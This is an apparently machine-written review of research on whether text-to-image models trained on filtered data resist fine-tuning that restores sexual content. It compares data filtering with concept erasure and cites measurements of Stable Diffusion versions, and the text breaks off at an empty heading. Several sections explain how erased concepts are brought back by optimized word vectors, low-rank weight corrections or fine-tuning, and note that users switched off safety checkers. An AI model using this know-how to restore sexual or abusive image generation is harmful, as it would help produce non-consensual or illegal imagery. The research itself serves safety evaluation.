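# Whether image models trained on filtered data resist later fine-tuning toward sexual content

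## Filtering, erasure and fine-tuning in image generators

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images from the web, some of them pornographic. One way to keep a model from generating sexual images is data filtering, which means removing the pornographic images before training. Another is concept erasure, which means training on all the images and then changing the model so that it no longer generates sexual ones.

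A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, gives up control over how people use the model. Anyone can run a model with open weights on their own machine or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of images of their choice. Researchers study how many images and how much computing a person needs to make a base model (the general generator as the developer released it) produce sexual content, and whether adding an ability the model never learned takes more images or computing than restoring one the developer suppressed.

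### The parts of a text-to-image model

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open image models. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of numbers. An autoencoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A denoising network, usually a U-Net, turns random noise into a latent that fits the prompt. According to the model card that Microsoft carries for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers for each position in the grid. This reduces a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

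Training teaches the network to remove noise from images. The training program compresses a captioned image to a latent and adds a known amount of random noise, ε. The network predicts this noise from the noisy latent z, the noise level t and the encoded caption c. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖², where ε_θ is the network's prediction. The caption helps reduce this error when its words correlate with visible features. For example, if the latent is too noisy to show what the image contains and the caption mentions a dog, a prediction that favors dog shapes will be more accurate on average. Over many repetitions, the network learns to associate words with shapes, mostly through its cross-attention layers, which let each region of the image use the relevant parts of the caption. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and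 removes its estimate of the noise step by step.

These associations follow the training data closely, even where nobody intended them. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, searched the data behind the first Stable Diffusion for the 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90% of them, against an average of 22% for 50 countries. When they gave the model the same kind of phrase as a prompt, without asking for nudity, more than 75% of the pictures for Japan were nudes, against 35% on average.

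However, image models do not rely only on words to produce a concept. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared the layers that read the prompt with those that do not. The layers that do not read the prompt contributed to the features of a car whether or not the prompt included the word "car". Breaking the link between a word and a picture can therefore leave much of the model's ability to produce that picture intact.

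*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that, because training all three parts is expensive, developers usually train only the U-Net from scratch and reuse a text encoder and autoencoder from earlier work, with their weights frozen. Rombach and colleagues, however, trained the text encoder together with the U-Net. Filtering the U-Net's training images leaves the reused parts unchanged. Stable Diffusion 2, the best-known filtered model, had a U-Net trained on filtered images, but Schramowski and colleagues point out that its developers did not filter the data used to train its text encoder. Such an encoder may still give sexual words distinct codes, even if the U-Net was trained on few matching images.

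### Where each safeguard acts

Data filtering removes images from the training set before training begins. Because billions of images are too many to inspect by hand, a classifier scores each one and the developer removes those above a chosen threshold. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) released 5.85 billion image-text pairs with scores from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). They marked 3% of the images, roughly 175 million, as sexual but left them in so that each developer could decide whether to remove them. Stable Diffusion 2 and a later version both count as filtered, though their thresholds differed widely. For Stable Diffusion 2, the developers used a threshold of 0.1, which the model card calls conservative because it removes even slightly suspect images. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, they trained the later version for another 220,000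 steps with a threshold of 0.98, which removes only images rated almost certainly unsafe.

Classifiers also make mistakes. One that Schuhmann and colleagues tested caught 96.45% of sexual images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones. Those rates cannot hold for the whole collection, because the false alarms alone would exceed the 3% of images that carry the mark. The test set drew equally on five categories, including drawings, and the group later switched to a different classifier. If a collection held 100 million sexual images, even a filter that missed only 3.55% of them would leave about 3.5 million for the model to learn from. Creţu and colleagues note that "sexually explicit conduct" is also hard to define, and that neither policy documents nor academic papers agree on what data filtering means.

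OpenAI, which does not release the weights of its DALL·E image models, filtered the training data for DALL·E 2 strictly, preferring to lose good images rather than keep bad ones. The filters removed about 5% of the data, including many harmless pictures, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* adds that filtering can amplify biases in the remaining data, which the company tried to correct by giving some images more weight. For the next model, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* says the company changed the threshold of its broad sexual filters and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualization. OpenAI had filtered strictly because adding data to a model later is much easier than making it forget. This is a good argument for a developer who controls all later training, but when a model's weights are open, anyone can just as easily train it on the kinds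 of images that were removed.

Concept erasure changes a model's weights after training. The method of Gandikota and colleagues needs only the name of the concept and no new images. It fine-tunes the model to steer away from whatever that name would have produced. This takes less computation than retraining. They cite a figure of 150,000 GPU hours for training Stable Diffusion 2 on filtered data, which is hardly practical to repeat each time a developer discovers a problem. They also claimed that users cannot circumvent erasure even when they hold the weights. That is a fair contrast with filters that a user can delete, but it does not settle what happens when the user resumes training.

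An output checker inspects finished images without changing the model. This can work well on a hosted service, because users have no access to the checker. The Decoder describes one that OpenAI built to stop "racy" images from DALL·E 3. The first Stable Diffusion also came with a checker, but anyone who had the code could switch it off, and Schramowski and colleagues found a public website showing images that the checker would have blocked. Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2* repository keeps the text encoder, U-Net and autoencoder in separate folders, and its change history includes the entry "disable safety checker".

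Schramowski and colleagues proposed another option, which is to steer each image away from unsafe content as the model generates it. Their method relies on what the model has already learned about such content, so they advised against removing all of it from the training data. This advice suits a hosted service better than a public release, because a user with open weights can leave the steering out.

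### Fine-tuning, LoRA and personalization

Full fine-tuning starts from the released weights and adjusts all of them on new examples. The result is a second model as large as the first, and the training needs memory to match. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a small correction beside it:

W′ = W + BA

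If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. Because B starts as all zeros, the model's output initially matches the base model's and changes only as training proceeds.

In the example sizes used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, while a rank-8 correction holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. On the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA reduces the hardware and storage needed, but it does not by itself reduce the number of images a person has to collect.

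Small files are also easy to share. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that people are publishing a growing number of ready-made LoRA add-ons. Once someone has trained and shared an add-on, others only have to download it, so restoring a capability may require just one person to do the training.

Personalization is fine-tuning a model to one subject, such as a particular dog or vase. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) did this with three to five photographs and about five minutes on one data-centre GPU. They captioned each photograph with a rare word and the name of the subject's class, such as "dog". The rare word came to stand for that particular dog, while what the model had already learned about dogs in general supplied the poses, angles and lighting. With the wrong class name, or none, training took longer and gave worse results. So few photographs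 were enough because the model had already learned the class, and the same number might not teach it a class it had never seen.

### What it means to resist

Residual capability is what a filtered or erased model can still generate before any fine-tuning. Restoration effort is the number of images and the amount of compute needed to fine-tune the model to a stated level of capability. Any estimate of restoration effort has to specify that level, because a recognizable nude is easier to produce than images as good and as varied as those from an unfiltered model.

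Creţu and colleagues put both quantities into one inequality. A defence holds against a given adversary if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time spent adapting the model, t₂ the time to generate and check one picture, Q the number of pictures the person must generate to have a good chance of success, and t_max a period the developer considers long enough, say 20 years. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, a person has a 95% chance of success after 59 pictures. If half succeed, five pictures are enough. Generating a picture takes seconds on a GPU, so a patient person can succeed unless the model's residual capability is very low. For open weights, Creţu and colleagues want t₁ to come close to the effort of training a model from scratch. Current fine-tuning methods typically take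 less than an hour.

Calling a model resistant to fine-tuning can mean three things. In the strongest sense, the content never appears, however long the training runs. People often mean something weaker, either that fine-tuning works but takes more data or training, or that it works but leaves a worse model. As an example of such damage, Ruiz and colleagues found that models trained on a few pictures of one subject gradually lost the ability to draw others of its class. An experiment that finds one of these effects provides little evidence about the other two.

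The difficulty of restoring sexual content through fine-tuning matters chiefly when someone sets out to do it. That person can choose the images and length of training to suit, and can try again after a failure. Someone who fine-tunes for a harmless purpose, such as matching the style of a picture book, does not want to restore sexual content but might do so by accident. Someone who only writes prompts is limited to what the model can still produce after filtering, so a filter can protect them from unwanted nudity, or frustrate their search for it, even if fine-tuning could easily restore the capability.

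### Measuring sexual content: I2P and NudeNet

Most of the evidence on residual capability depends on a set of prompts and a detector. The usual prompts are I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues collected from a public website of Stable Diffusion users' work. They searched it with 26 keywords and phrases for seven kinds of content, including sexual content, violence and self-harm, and kept 4,703 distinct prompts. An automatic scorer rates the wording of only 1.5% of these as toxic, so I2P is better for measuring how often unsafe pictures turn up in ordinary use than for measuring what a determined person could get. I2P results do reflect deliberate tuning. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) compared models and found that a version of Stable Diffusion tuned for sexualized pictures stood out clearly. Paella also stood out, although it had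 no such tuning and its training data came from the same LAION-5B collection as the other models' data, so a difference in scores may not be an effect of the data.

NudeNet, the usual detector, marks body parts in a picture and gives each a confidence score. Its current page on PyPI, a public library of software packages, lists 18 labels, including faces, feet, armpits and covered body parts, while an older PyPI page has a different list. A count of "nudity" thus depends on the version and on which labels the researchers include. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, but combined NudeNet with a second, broader classifier and called a picture inappropriate if either one flagged it. By that rule, 35% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the sexual prompts were inappropriate, with a false-alarm rate of around 6%. Gandikota and colleagues ran the full prompt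 set through the same model and reported 796 pictures with exposed body parts. The two figures do not conflict, but they are not directly comparable.

### Three kinds of sexual content

Nearly all of these measurements concern nudity in general, which is often lawful when it depicts adults. Non-consensual imagery also involves a real person's likeness. A filter on sexual pictures does not stop a model from learning likenesses, so a reduction in nudity does not measure that part of the harm.

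United States law defines child sexual abuse material as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Many countries already criminalize photographic AI-generated material that reproduces the likeness of real children, but the legal status of drawings and other fictional depictions varies. Creţu and colleagues explain that removing only the illegal images from training data is not enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned from separate pictures. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend keeping images of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. For legal and ethical reasons, Creţu and colleagues tested this kind of filter on a harmless stand-in, pictures of a child wearing glasses. Their approach assumes that the stand-in is about as hard to filter and to relearn as the real material.

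## Why a missing concept might cost more to add than a suppressed one

An image model might not draw nudes because it never learned to, or because it learned and then lost the connection between the prompt and the picture. If it never learned, a person who fine-tunes it has to teach it what a nude looks like, whereas a much smaller change may be enough to restore a lost connection. This is the main reason to expect data filtering to hold up better than concept erasure once the weights are public. The main reason to doubt it is that a filter removes only part of what a model needs to draw a nude.

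### Cutting the link between words and pictures

Many erasure methods change the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. In simplified form, such a layer multiplies an encoded word, the vector c, by a weight matrix W. It passes the result, v = Wc, to the rest of the network, which turns it into shapes and textures. Suppose an erasure method replaces W with W′, so that the word "nude" now gives v′ and the network draws a clothed figure. The layers that draw bare skin are unchanged, but they no longer receive v. One small correction brings it back:

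W″ = W′ + (v − v′)cᵀ / ‖c‖²

Multiplying W″ by c gives v′ + (v − v′) = v. The correction has rank one, the lowest rank that LoRA can use, and it affects other words only to the extent that their vectors overlap with c. A real prompt spreads a concept over several words and layers, so an actual repair takes more than one such correction. But if the network never learned to draw the concept, there is no v to restore, and training has to build the shapes and textures too.

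*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) calls this kind of erasure guidance-based avoidance and contrasts it with destruction-based removal, which makes the model less likely to produce the concept whatever the input. The researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, targeting ten objects and three art styles. Then, without changing the weights, they searched for inputs that would bring each concept back.

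UCE, a method that edits only cross-attention weights, cut the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept to 4.4%. When Lu and colleagues optimized a word's vector to bring the concept back, the share rose to 71.2%. With gradient ascent, which trains the model directly against the concept, the share was only 0.6% after the same search. But gradient ascent also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognized in 52.2% of pictures, against 75.0% with UCE. The argument that a suppressed concept is easy to restore therefore applies best to the gentlest suppression methods.

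An erased model can also retain a concept that a search over prompts does not find. Lu and colleagues ran the first ten of 50 denoising steps on the original model and the rest on an erased model. A model erased with STEREO produced the concept in 21.2% of pictures, compared with 6.3% when attacked with optimized word vectors. The unfinished picture makes the concept easier to produce because it already supplies some of it, but the model erased by gradient ascent still produced it in only 3.2% of pictures.

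None of these tests trained the model any further. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, did so with image classifiers, which label pictures instead of generating them. They made classifiers unlearn particular training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the rest of the training data raised it to nearly 100%, while a control model retrained from scratch without the examples stayed at 50%. The argument predicts this difference, although labelling a picture is much easier than generating one.

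Results from image generators are less consistent. *UNO* (2025) gave unlearned generators 20 examples of the forgotten class and 50 training updates, and compared them with a generator retrained without that class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten digit than the retrained one did. The erasure method of Gandikota and colleagues was particularly resistant. These were single runs, and the outcome differed sharply between datasets, but they show that a suppressed concept does not always return more easily than a missing one. This may be because some methods push a model so far from a concept that relearning it is harder than learning it for the first time.

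### What a filter leaves behind

A training set without pornography still contains faces, hands, athletes and people in swimwear, and often medical images, statues and paintings of nudes. A network can learn from these how light falls on skin and how bodies bend. It may lack only some anatomy and sexual acts. How much remains depends on the filter. The strict threshold used for Stable Diffusion 2 probably also removed many swimwear and medical pictures, while the looser one used for the later version would have left most of them in.

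The text encoder may also supply part of the missing concept. Stable Diffusion 2 uses an encoder trained on unfiltered data. If that encoder already distinguishes sexual words, fine-tuning only has to link their embeddings to images. It is unclear how finely the encoder distinguishes them.

Researchers have mostly used simple shapes to study whether a model can assemble a picture from parts it learned separately. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on circles and triangles of two colors and two sizes, leaving out some combinations. The models learned to draw the missing combinations, but only once they could control shape, color and size together. The researchers scored each combination by multiplying the accuracies for its three properties, so accuracies of 90% each give a score of 73%, which drops to 8%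 if one of them falls to 10%.

They described the timing with a simple formula. If a model has a chance p of learning each part at every training step, and a concept has n independent parts, the chance that it has learned them all after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p at 5%, the chance after 20 steps is 64% for a concept with one part and 17% for a concept with four. After 60 steps, the figures are 95% and 83%. A complex ability can thus seem to appear suddenly even though its parts developed steadily. A filtered model that lacks a single part may therefore look entirely incapable, and someone fine-tuning it may need to supply only that part.

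A model may even have learned every component of an image and still fail to produce it when prompted. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. Ordinary prompts worked after about 8,000 training steps in some runs and never worked in others. But from around 6,000 steps, the researchers could consistently get small blue circles by adjusting the network's internal signals or exaggerating the color in the input. Before that, nothing they tried worked. The later training seems mainly to have taught the model to link prompts to an ability it already had.

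Park and colleagues found the same gap with photographs of faces. After two million training steps, one model still did not draw women with hats when prompted, but it did after an internal adjustment. A filtered model that fails on sexual prompts could be in a similar state. If so, fine-tuning it would be much like repairing a suppressed model.

Models do not always combine what they have learned, though. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tested models on computer-drawn scenes of simple objects and found that they could draw more objects than they had seen in training in some set-ups but not in others. In the successful models, each part of the picture depended on only a few pixels and a few parts of the instruction. Imposing this property on a failing model made it succeed. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025)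 sets out mathematical conditions under which combining concepts works, and a set-up that did not come close to meeting them failed. The parts of a body join and change with the pose, so these results with separate objects may overstate how easily a model can assemble a nude.

Fine-tuning also failed in one experiment by Okawa and colleagues. Their model had learned to associate small size with other properties, so it drew small triangles when asked for circles. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations did not correct this and sometimes overwrote the model's earlier abilities. They warned against applying such results directly to large models. Indeed, Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning could reintroduce a concept into a more realistic model even after perfect filtering.

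### How many images a concept needs

The number of images a model needs depends on the concept it has to learn. When Okawa and colleagues varied the number of examples of one combination from 0 to 300, their model learned to change color after about ten examples, but learned to change shape only above a higher threshold. They suggested that an imperfect filter might therefore be good enough if it leaves fewer images than the model needs to learn the concept.

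In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated such thresholds for real models. They estimated that the direct method, training many models with different numbers of pictures of one person or artist, could cost $10 million for a single concept. Instead, they took sets of 400 people or artists with different numbers of pictures in the training data, generated 1,000 images of each, and looked for the number of training pictures at which the likeness improved sharply.

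For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold was 112 images for classical artists and 364 for celebrities. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figures were 185 and 527, and the researchers suspected that its different text encoder explained the increase. Politicians and modern artists fell in between. The method assumes that all the people in a set are equally easy to learn and that every picture helps equally. The second assumption does not hold in practice; one celebrity appeared in 706 images but was alone in only six, and the model drew her poorly.

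These thresholds apply to pictures scattered among billions of others during the original training. They indicate how thorough a filter must be, not how many pictures fine-tuning needs. If a similar threshold applied to nudity, a filter that left 3.5 million sexual images in the data would be far too weak. Fine-tuning concentrates training on the chosen pictures, which helps explain why personalization needs only a few.

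Those few images only have to show what distinguishes one face or one dog, which is the same in every picture. Adult nudity is a broader domain, with pictures that vary in body type, age, pose, viewpoint and number of people. A model that lacks this variety has to learn it from examples or assemble it from parts it already knows.

A style falls somewhere between a subject and a domain. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on 9.11 million photographs after filtering out art, using a text encoder trained only on text. They then trained LoRA add-ons for 17 artists, each on 9 to 50 paintings (22 on average). The resulting images scored 0.34 on an automatic measure of style, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. Human raters judged them about equal to images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same kind of add-on.

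This is strong evidence that a person can add one narrow part of a filtered domain with little effort. The filtering was imperfect. Ren and colleagues found some art in about 0.7% of the images they inspected, which would be roughly 65,000 images across the whole set, but they found no paintings. No single add-on taught the model art in general. The missing training still made a difference for StyleAligned, a different method that relies on a model's earlier exposure to art. It scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.22 on the filtered model.

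Making a model's images of a concept more varied takes more and more training images because returns diminish. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared 34 models on 4,029 concepts and found that performance rose linearly only when the number of training images grew exponentially. If going from 100 to 1,000 images improves a score by one point, the next point takes another 9,000 images. The main measure for the 24 image generators was how attractive their pictures looked, although measures of fit to the prompt showed similar trends. The study compared concepts in finished models, so it does not give a rate for fine-tuning, but it suggests that passable results may come early and varied, polished ones much later.

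### Suppressed, partly learned and absent

These arguments lead to different predictions for three starting points.

| State before fine-tuning | Images needed | Speed of return | Variety of what returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed: the visual features remain but prompts no longer reach them | Few, possibly none showing the content | Fast | Wide, including things that the new images do not show |
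| Partly learned: the model can draw bodies and skin but lacks some anatomy or acts | Few for a simple nude, more for the missing parts | Fast at first, then slower | Wide in pose and setting, narrow in the missing parts |
| Absent: the model has no closely related features | Many, and more for a broader domain | Slow | Mostly close to the new images |

Most filtered models probably belong in the middle row. A developer would have to remove far more than pornography to reach the bottom row. Creţu and colleagues cite a model that Nichol and colleagues trained on data without people. Its developers could not get it to draw people, even in harmless images, which makes it much less useful than an ordinary image generator.

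How much protection filtering gives depends heavily on how close the middle row is to the top one. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers trained small networks on artificial tasks, hid an ability through fine-tuning, and then trained for it again. The networks regained the ability in substantially fewer steps than a network without it needed to learn it. Networks that had only a weakly relevant ability were just slightly slower. If image models behave the same way, a filter that leaves bodies and skin in the data may give little extra protection.

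### Predictions that experiments can test

Fine-tuning a model on pictures without nudity is the clearest test of whether its ability to draw nudes is missing or only suppressed. This training may bring back a suppressed ability, but it should do little for a model that never learned to draw nudes.

Another test is to give an erased model and a filtered model the same sexual images and the same amount of training, then record how many images and training steps each needed to reach a stated level. The two should otherwise share their training data and design, since other differences could affect the result. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind, based on how quickly a model relearns what it had forgotten. If the filtered model takes no longer than the erased one, it probably already had the parts it needed.

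Researchers should test variety separately, by fine-tuning each model on a narrow set of pictures and then prompting it for kinds that the set left out. A suppressed model should produce many of them, as language models in *Erase or Hide?* (2025) recovered forgotten facts that were not in the new training data. A model that lacks the concept should produce only images close to the new pictures. A filtered model could match the suppressed one on simple nudes and fall behind on everything else. Filtering would then make it harder to build a general-purpose sexual image generator, but not to produce a single nude.

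## How much sexual content filtered models generate before and after harmless fine-tuning

How hard it is to restore sexual content depends partly on how much of it a filtered model can already generate. Most published measurements of this come from Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI released as version 2.0 in November 2022 and as version 2.1 two weeks later. In 2026, researchers instead trained one model several times on data with different shares of unsafe images, then fine-tuned each copy on harmless pictures.

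### How Stability AI filtered versions 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended filtering sexual images out of the training data as a protection against child abuse imagery. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote to users, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means nudity and pornography.) He told critics that they could add sexual content back through fine-tuning and, like OpenAI, he thought adding content was easier than removing it.

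According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers trained the U-Net of 2.0 from scratch for 1.4 million steps, using only images below the strict threshold of 0.1. They also left out images with low scores for visual appeal. At 2,048 images per step, the training used about 2.9 billion images, counting repeats.

Users soon found that 2.0 was worse at drawing people. Stability AI explained in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data, partly by wrongly flagging images. The developers therefore raised the filter's threshold to 0.98 for 2.1, which they trained from 2.0. The 512-pixel version was trained for 220,000 extra steps, all at the new threshold. The 768-pixel version was trained for 55,000 extra steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 at the new one, according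 to the model card reproduced by Hugging Face.

An image with a score of 0.5 was excluded from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 but allowed in the last stage of 2.1. If the batch size stayed the same, 220,000 steps cover about 450 million images, counting repeats. Stability AI said that the looser filter still removed adult content, but did not publish how many sexual images passed. In effect, 2.1 is a strictly filtered model that Stability AI fine-tuned on loosely filtered data. Researchers often use it as their example of a filtered model, but it is a poor test of strict filtering because any nudity it generates could come from the later training.

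Version 2.0 is a better test, but it changed the text encoder as well as the filter. It replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which was trained by the research group LAION. Users noticed that prompts naming the artist Greg Rutkowski no longer reproduced his style, even though Stability AI had not removed artists' work from the data. Fortune (2022) reported that the new way of encoding prompts had made the names of artists and celebrities less effective, and that the drop in sexual content came from cleaning the data. But if changing the encoder can weaken a style that much, it may also account for some of the drop in nudity.

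### Nudity tests of the two versions

Gandikota and colleagues also ran their I2P test on version 2.0. NudeNet found exposed body parts in 417 of the 4,703 pictures (8.9%), compared with 796 (16.9%) for version 1.4. At those rates, someone who picked I2P prompts at random would need 17 pictures from version 1.4 to have a 95% chance of at least one with exposed body parts. The filter used for version 2.0 raised that number to only 33.

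NudeNet often falsely detected male genitals, so Gandikota and colleagues checked that category by hand and found a 60% reduction in such content with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

Creţu and colleagues cite 150,000 GPU-hours for training version 2.0, but their source is the model card for version 1.4. The card for 2.0 lists 200,000 hours under a heading that still refers to version 1. Neither figure is a reliable record of how much compute the filtered training used, though both give an idea of the scale. A single GPU would need about 17 years to complete 150,000 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning would have to take roughly that much compute to meet Creţu and colleagues' standard.

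Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures for each prompt and found a smaller drop. On the sexual prompts in I2P, their two classifiers flagged 29% of the pictures from 2.0, compared with 35% from 1.4. Only about five points of the 2.0 figure are false alarms. One of the classifiers flags many kinds of disturbing images as well as nudity, which may help explain why the drop was smaller than in NudeNet's count. Across all of I2P, the rate barely changed, from 39% to 40%, as expected from a filter aimed only at sexual images.

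The filter reduced nudity much more for prompts that did not ask for it. For prompts combining a country's name with the word "body", the share of flagged pictures fell from 36% to 12%. Users are therefore much less likely to get a nude they didn't ask for from 2.0, but sexual prompts still produce one fairly often.

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested version 2.1 on the same I2P prompts. NudeNet made 743 detections in images from version 1.4 and 586 in images from version 2.1, a 21% drop that they called a minor improvement. They described 2.1 as retrained from scratch on curated data, but its developers had fine-tuned it from 2.0 on data that passed the looser filter.

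Their totals also count body parts rather than pictures, and many of these parts are not sexual. More than half of the detections for version 1.4 were armpits, bellies, feet and male chests. Detections of these fell by only 10%, while detections of female breasts, buttocks and genitals fell by 36%. The looser filter therefore reduced nudity more than the overall total suggests.

| Test | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Filtered version | Change |
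|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, pictures with exposed body parts | 796 | 417 (version 2.0) | −48% |
| I2P sexual prompts, share of pictures flagged | 35% | 29% (version 2.0) | −17% |
| "Body" prompts, share of pictures flagged | 36% | 12% (version 2.0) | −67% |
| I2P, all body parts detected | 743 | 586 (version 2.1) | −21% |
| I2P, female breasts, buttocks and genitals detected | 320 | 205 (version 2.1) | −36% |

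None of these tests measured how realistic or varied the nudes were, so a filtered model could produce half as many and also render them poorly. But a model that shows exposed body parts for one I2P prompt in eleven has learned something about nudity. Fine-tuning 2.0 on sexual images would therefore measure how much training it takes to improve a weak ability. Teaching a model that had none could take much more.

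### Whether SDXL counts as filtered

Stability AI's next major image model, SDXL, may not count as a filtered base model. The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.98 apply to the version 2 models and do not show whether the company filtered SDXL's training data as strictly or with the same classifier. If SDXL learned from many sexual images, the ease of fine-tuning it to produce more of them is not evidence against data filtering.

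*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) compared open models released since 2022, including SDXL. Newer models generally produced more unsafe images. Nudity stayed relatively stable, while images of self-harm increased substantially. The researchers suggested that most major developers filter sexual images out of their training data but pay less attention to other harms. This plausibly explains the general trend, but it does not show what the developers of any particular model removed.

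### One model trained on different shares of unsafe images

Released models differ in design, text encoder and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a filter. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model, PRX, several times and changed only the training images. They used about 8 million captioned pictures made by the image generators FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard, an automatic safety classifier, flagged 96,000 of these pictures (1.2%) as unsafe. Its nine categories of unsafe content include violence, self-harm and weapons as well as sexual content and nudity.

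The researchers trained one copy of PRX without the flagged pictures and another on the original mix. They trained two more with the flagged pictures repeated to make up 5% of the training set for one and 9.6% for the other. They then gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 designed to produce unsafe pictures, 1,000 for each category, and used LlavaGuard to judge the output.

| Unsafe share of training images | All unsafe output | Sexual content | Nudity |
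|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| 9.6%, in about 8.6 million images | 26.4% | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| 9.6%, in 1 million images | 26.2% | 4.5% | 5.7% |

Filtering reduced sexual content and nudity more than the other categories. Removing the flagged images from the original mix cut the two together from 7.7% to 5.1% of all output, a drop of about a third, while the other seven categories together fell by 11%. Friedrich and colleagues suggested that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, while the hatefulness of a scene depends more on context.

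The fully filtered model still produced some nudity. Of the 10,000 prompts, 2,000 concerned sexual content or nudity, so at most about a quarter of those 2,000 could have produced a matching picture. For the model trained on 1 million images, 9.6% of them unsafe, at most about half could have.

Friedrich and colleagues described the overall trend with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. If p is the percentage of unsafe training images, the predicted percentage of unsafe output is

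q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

At p = 1.2, half of the possible increase has already occurred. Raising the share from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one point to the rate. This may be partly because the larger shares repeated the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, about nine times each at 9.6%. More varied pictures might have raised the rate further.

Safe prompts produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, whatever the training data. In Stable Diffusion, by contrast, filtering greatly reduced nudity in response to "body" prompts, possibly because its web training data associated some ordinary phrases with pornography. The captions for the FLUX and Midjourney pictures may not have had those associations. Filtering may therefore make a difference to ordinary users of models trained on web data.

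#### Proportion and number

The share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, the model trained on 8 million images produced 20.6% unsafe pictures and the one trained on 1 million produced 21.5%, a difference that chance could explain. With only 100,000 images, the rate was somewhat higher, at 23.5%, which the researchers attributed to the lack of variety in so small a set. When they put all 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million, raising their share to 9.6%, the rate rose to 26.2%. They concluded that above about a million images, removing a given fraction of the unsafe material works equally well at any scale.

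However, all the models trained for the same number of steps, which covered 25.6 million images, counting repeats. A model therefore trained on unsafe images about 310,000 times when their share was 1.2% and about 2.5 million times when it was 9.6%, regardless of how many different ones there were. The experiment separates the share of unsafe images from the number of different ones, but not from the number of times the model trains on them.

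The number of different unsafe images may still matter for sexual content. When unsafe images made up 1.2% of the training set, sexual content and nudity together made up 6.3% of output with 12,000 unsafe images and 7.7% with 96,000. Each figure comes from one training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

If the share of sexual images matters rather than the number, a filter that misses many images could still be effective. In LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion images, 3.5 million missed sexual images would make up 0.06%. The fitted curve then puts the unsafe rate only 0.3 points above that of a fully filtered model. This is hard to reconcile with Verma and colleagues' estimate that a few hundred pictures among billions were enough for a model to learn a celebrity's face. Friedrich and colleagues tested no shares between 0% and 1.2%, and their largest training set was hundreds of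 times smaller than LAION-5B.

#### How reliable the figures are

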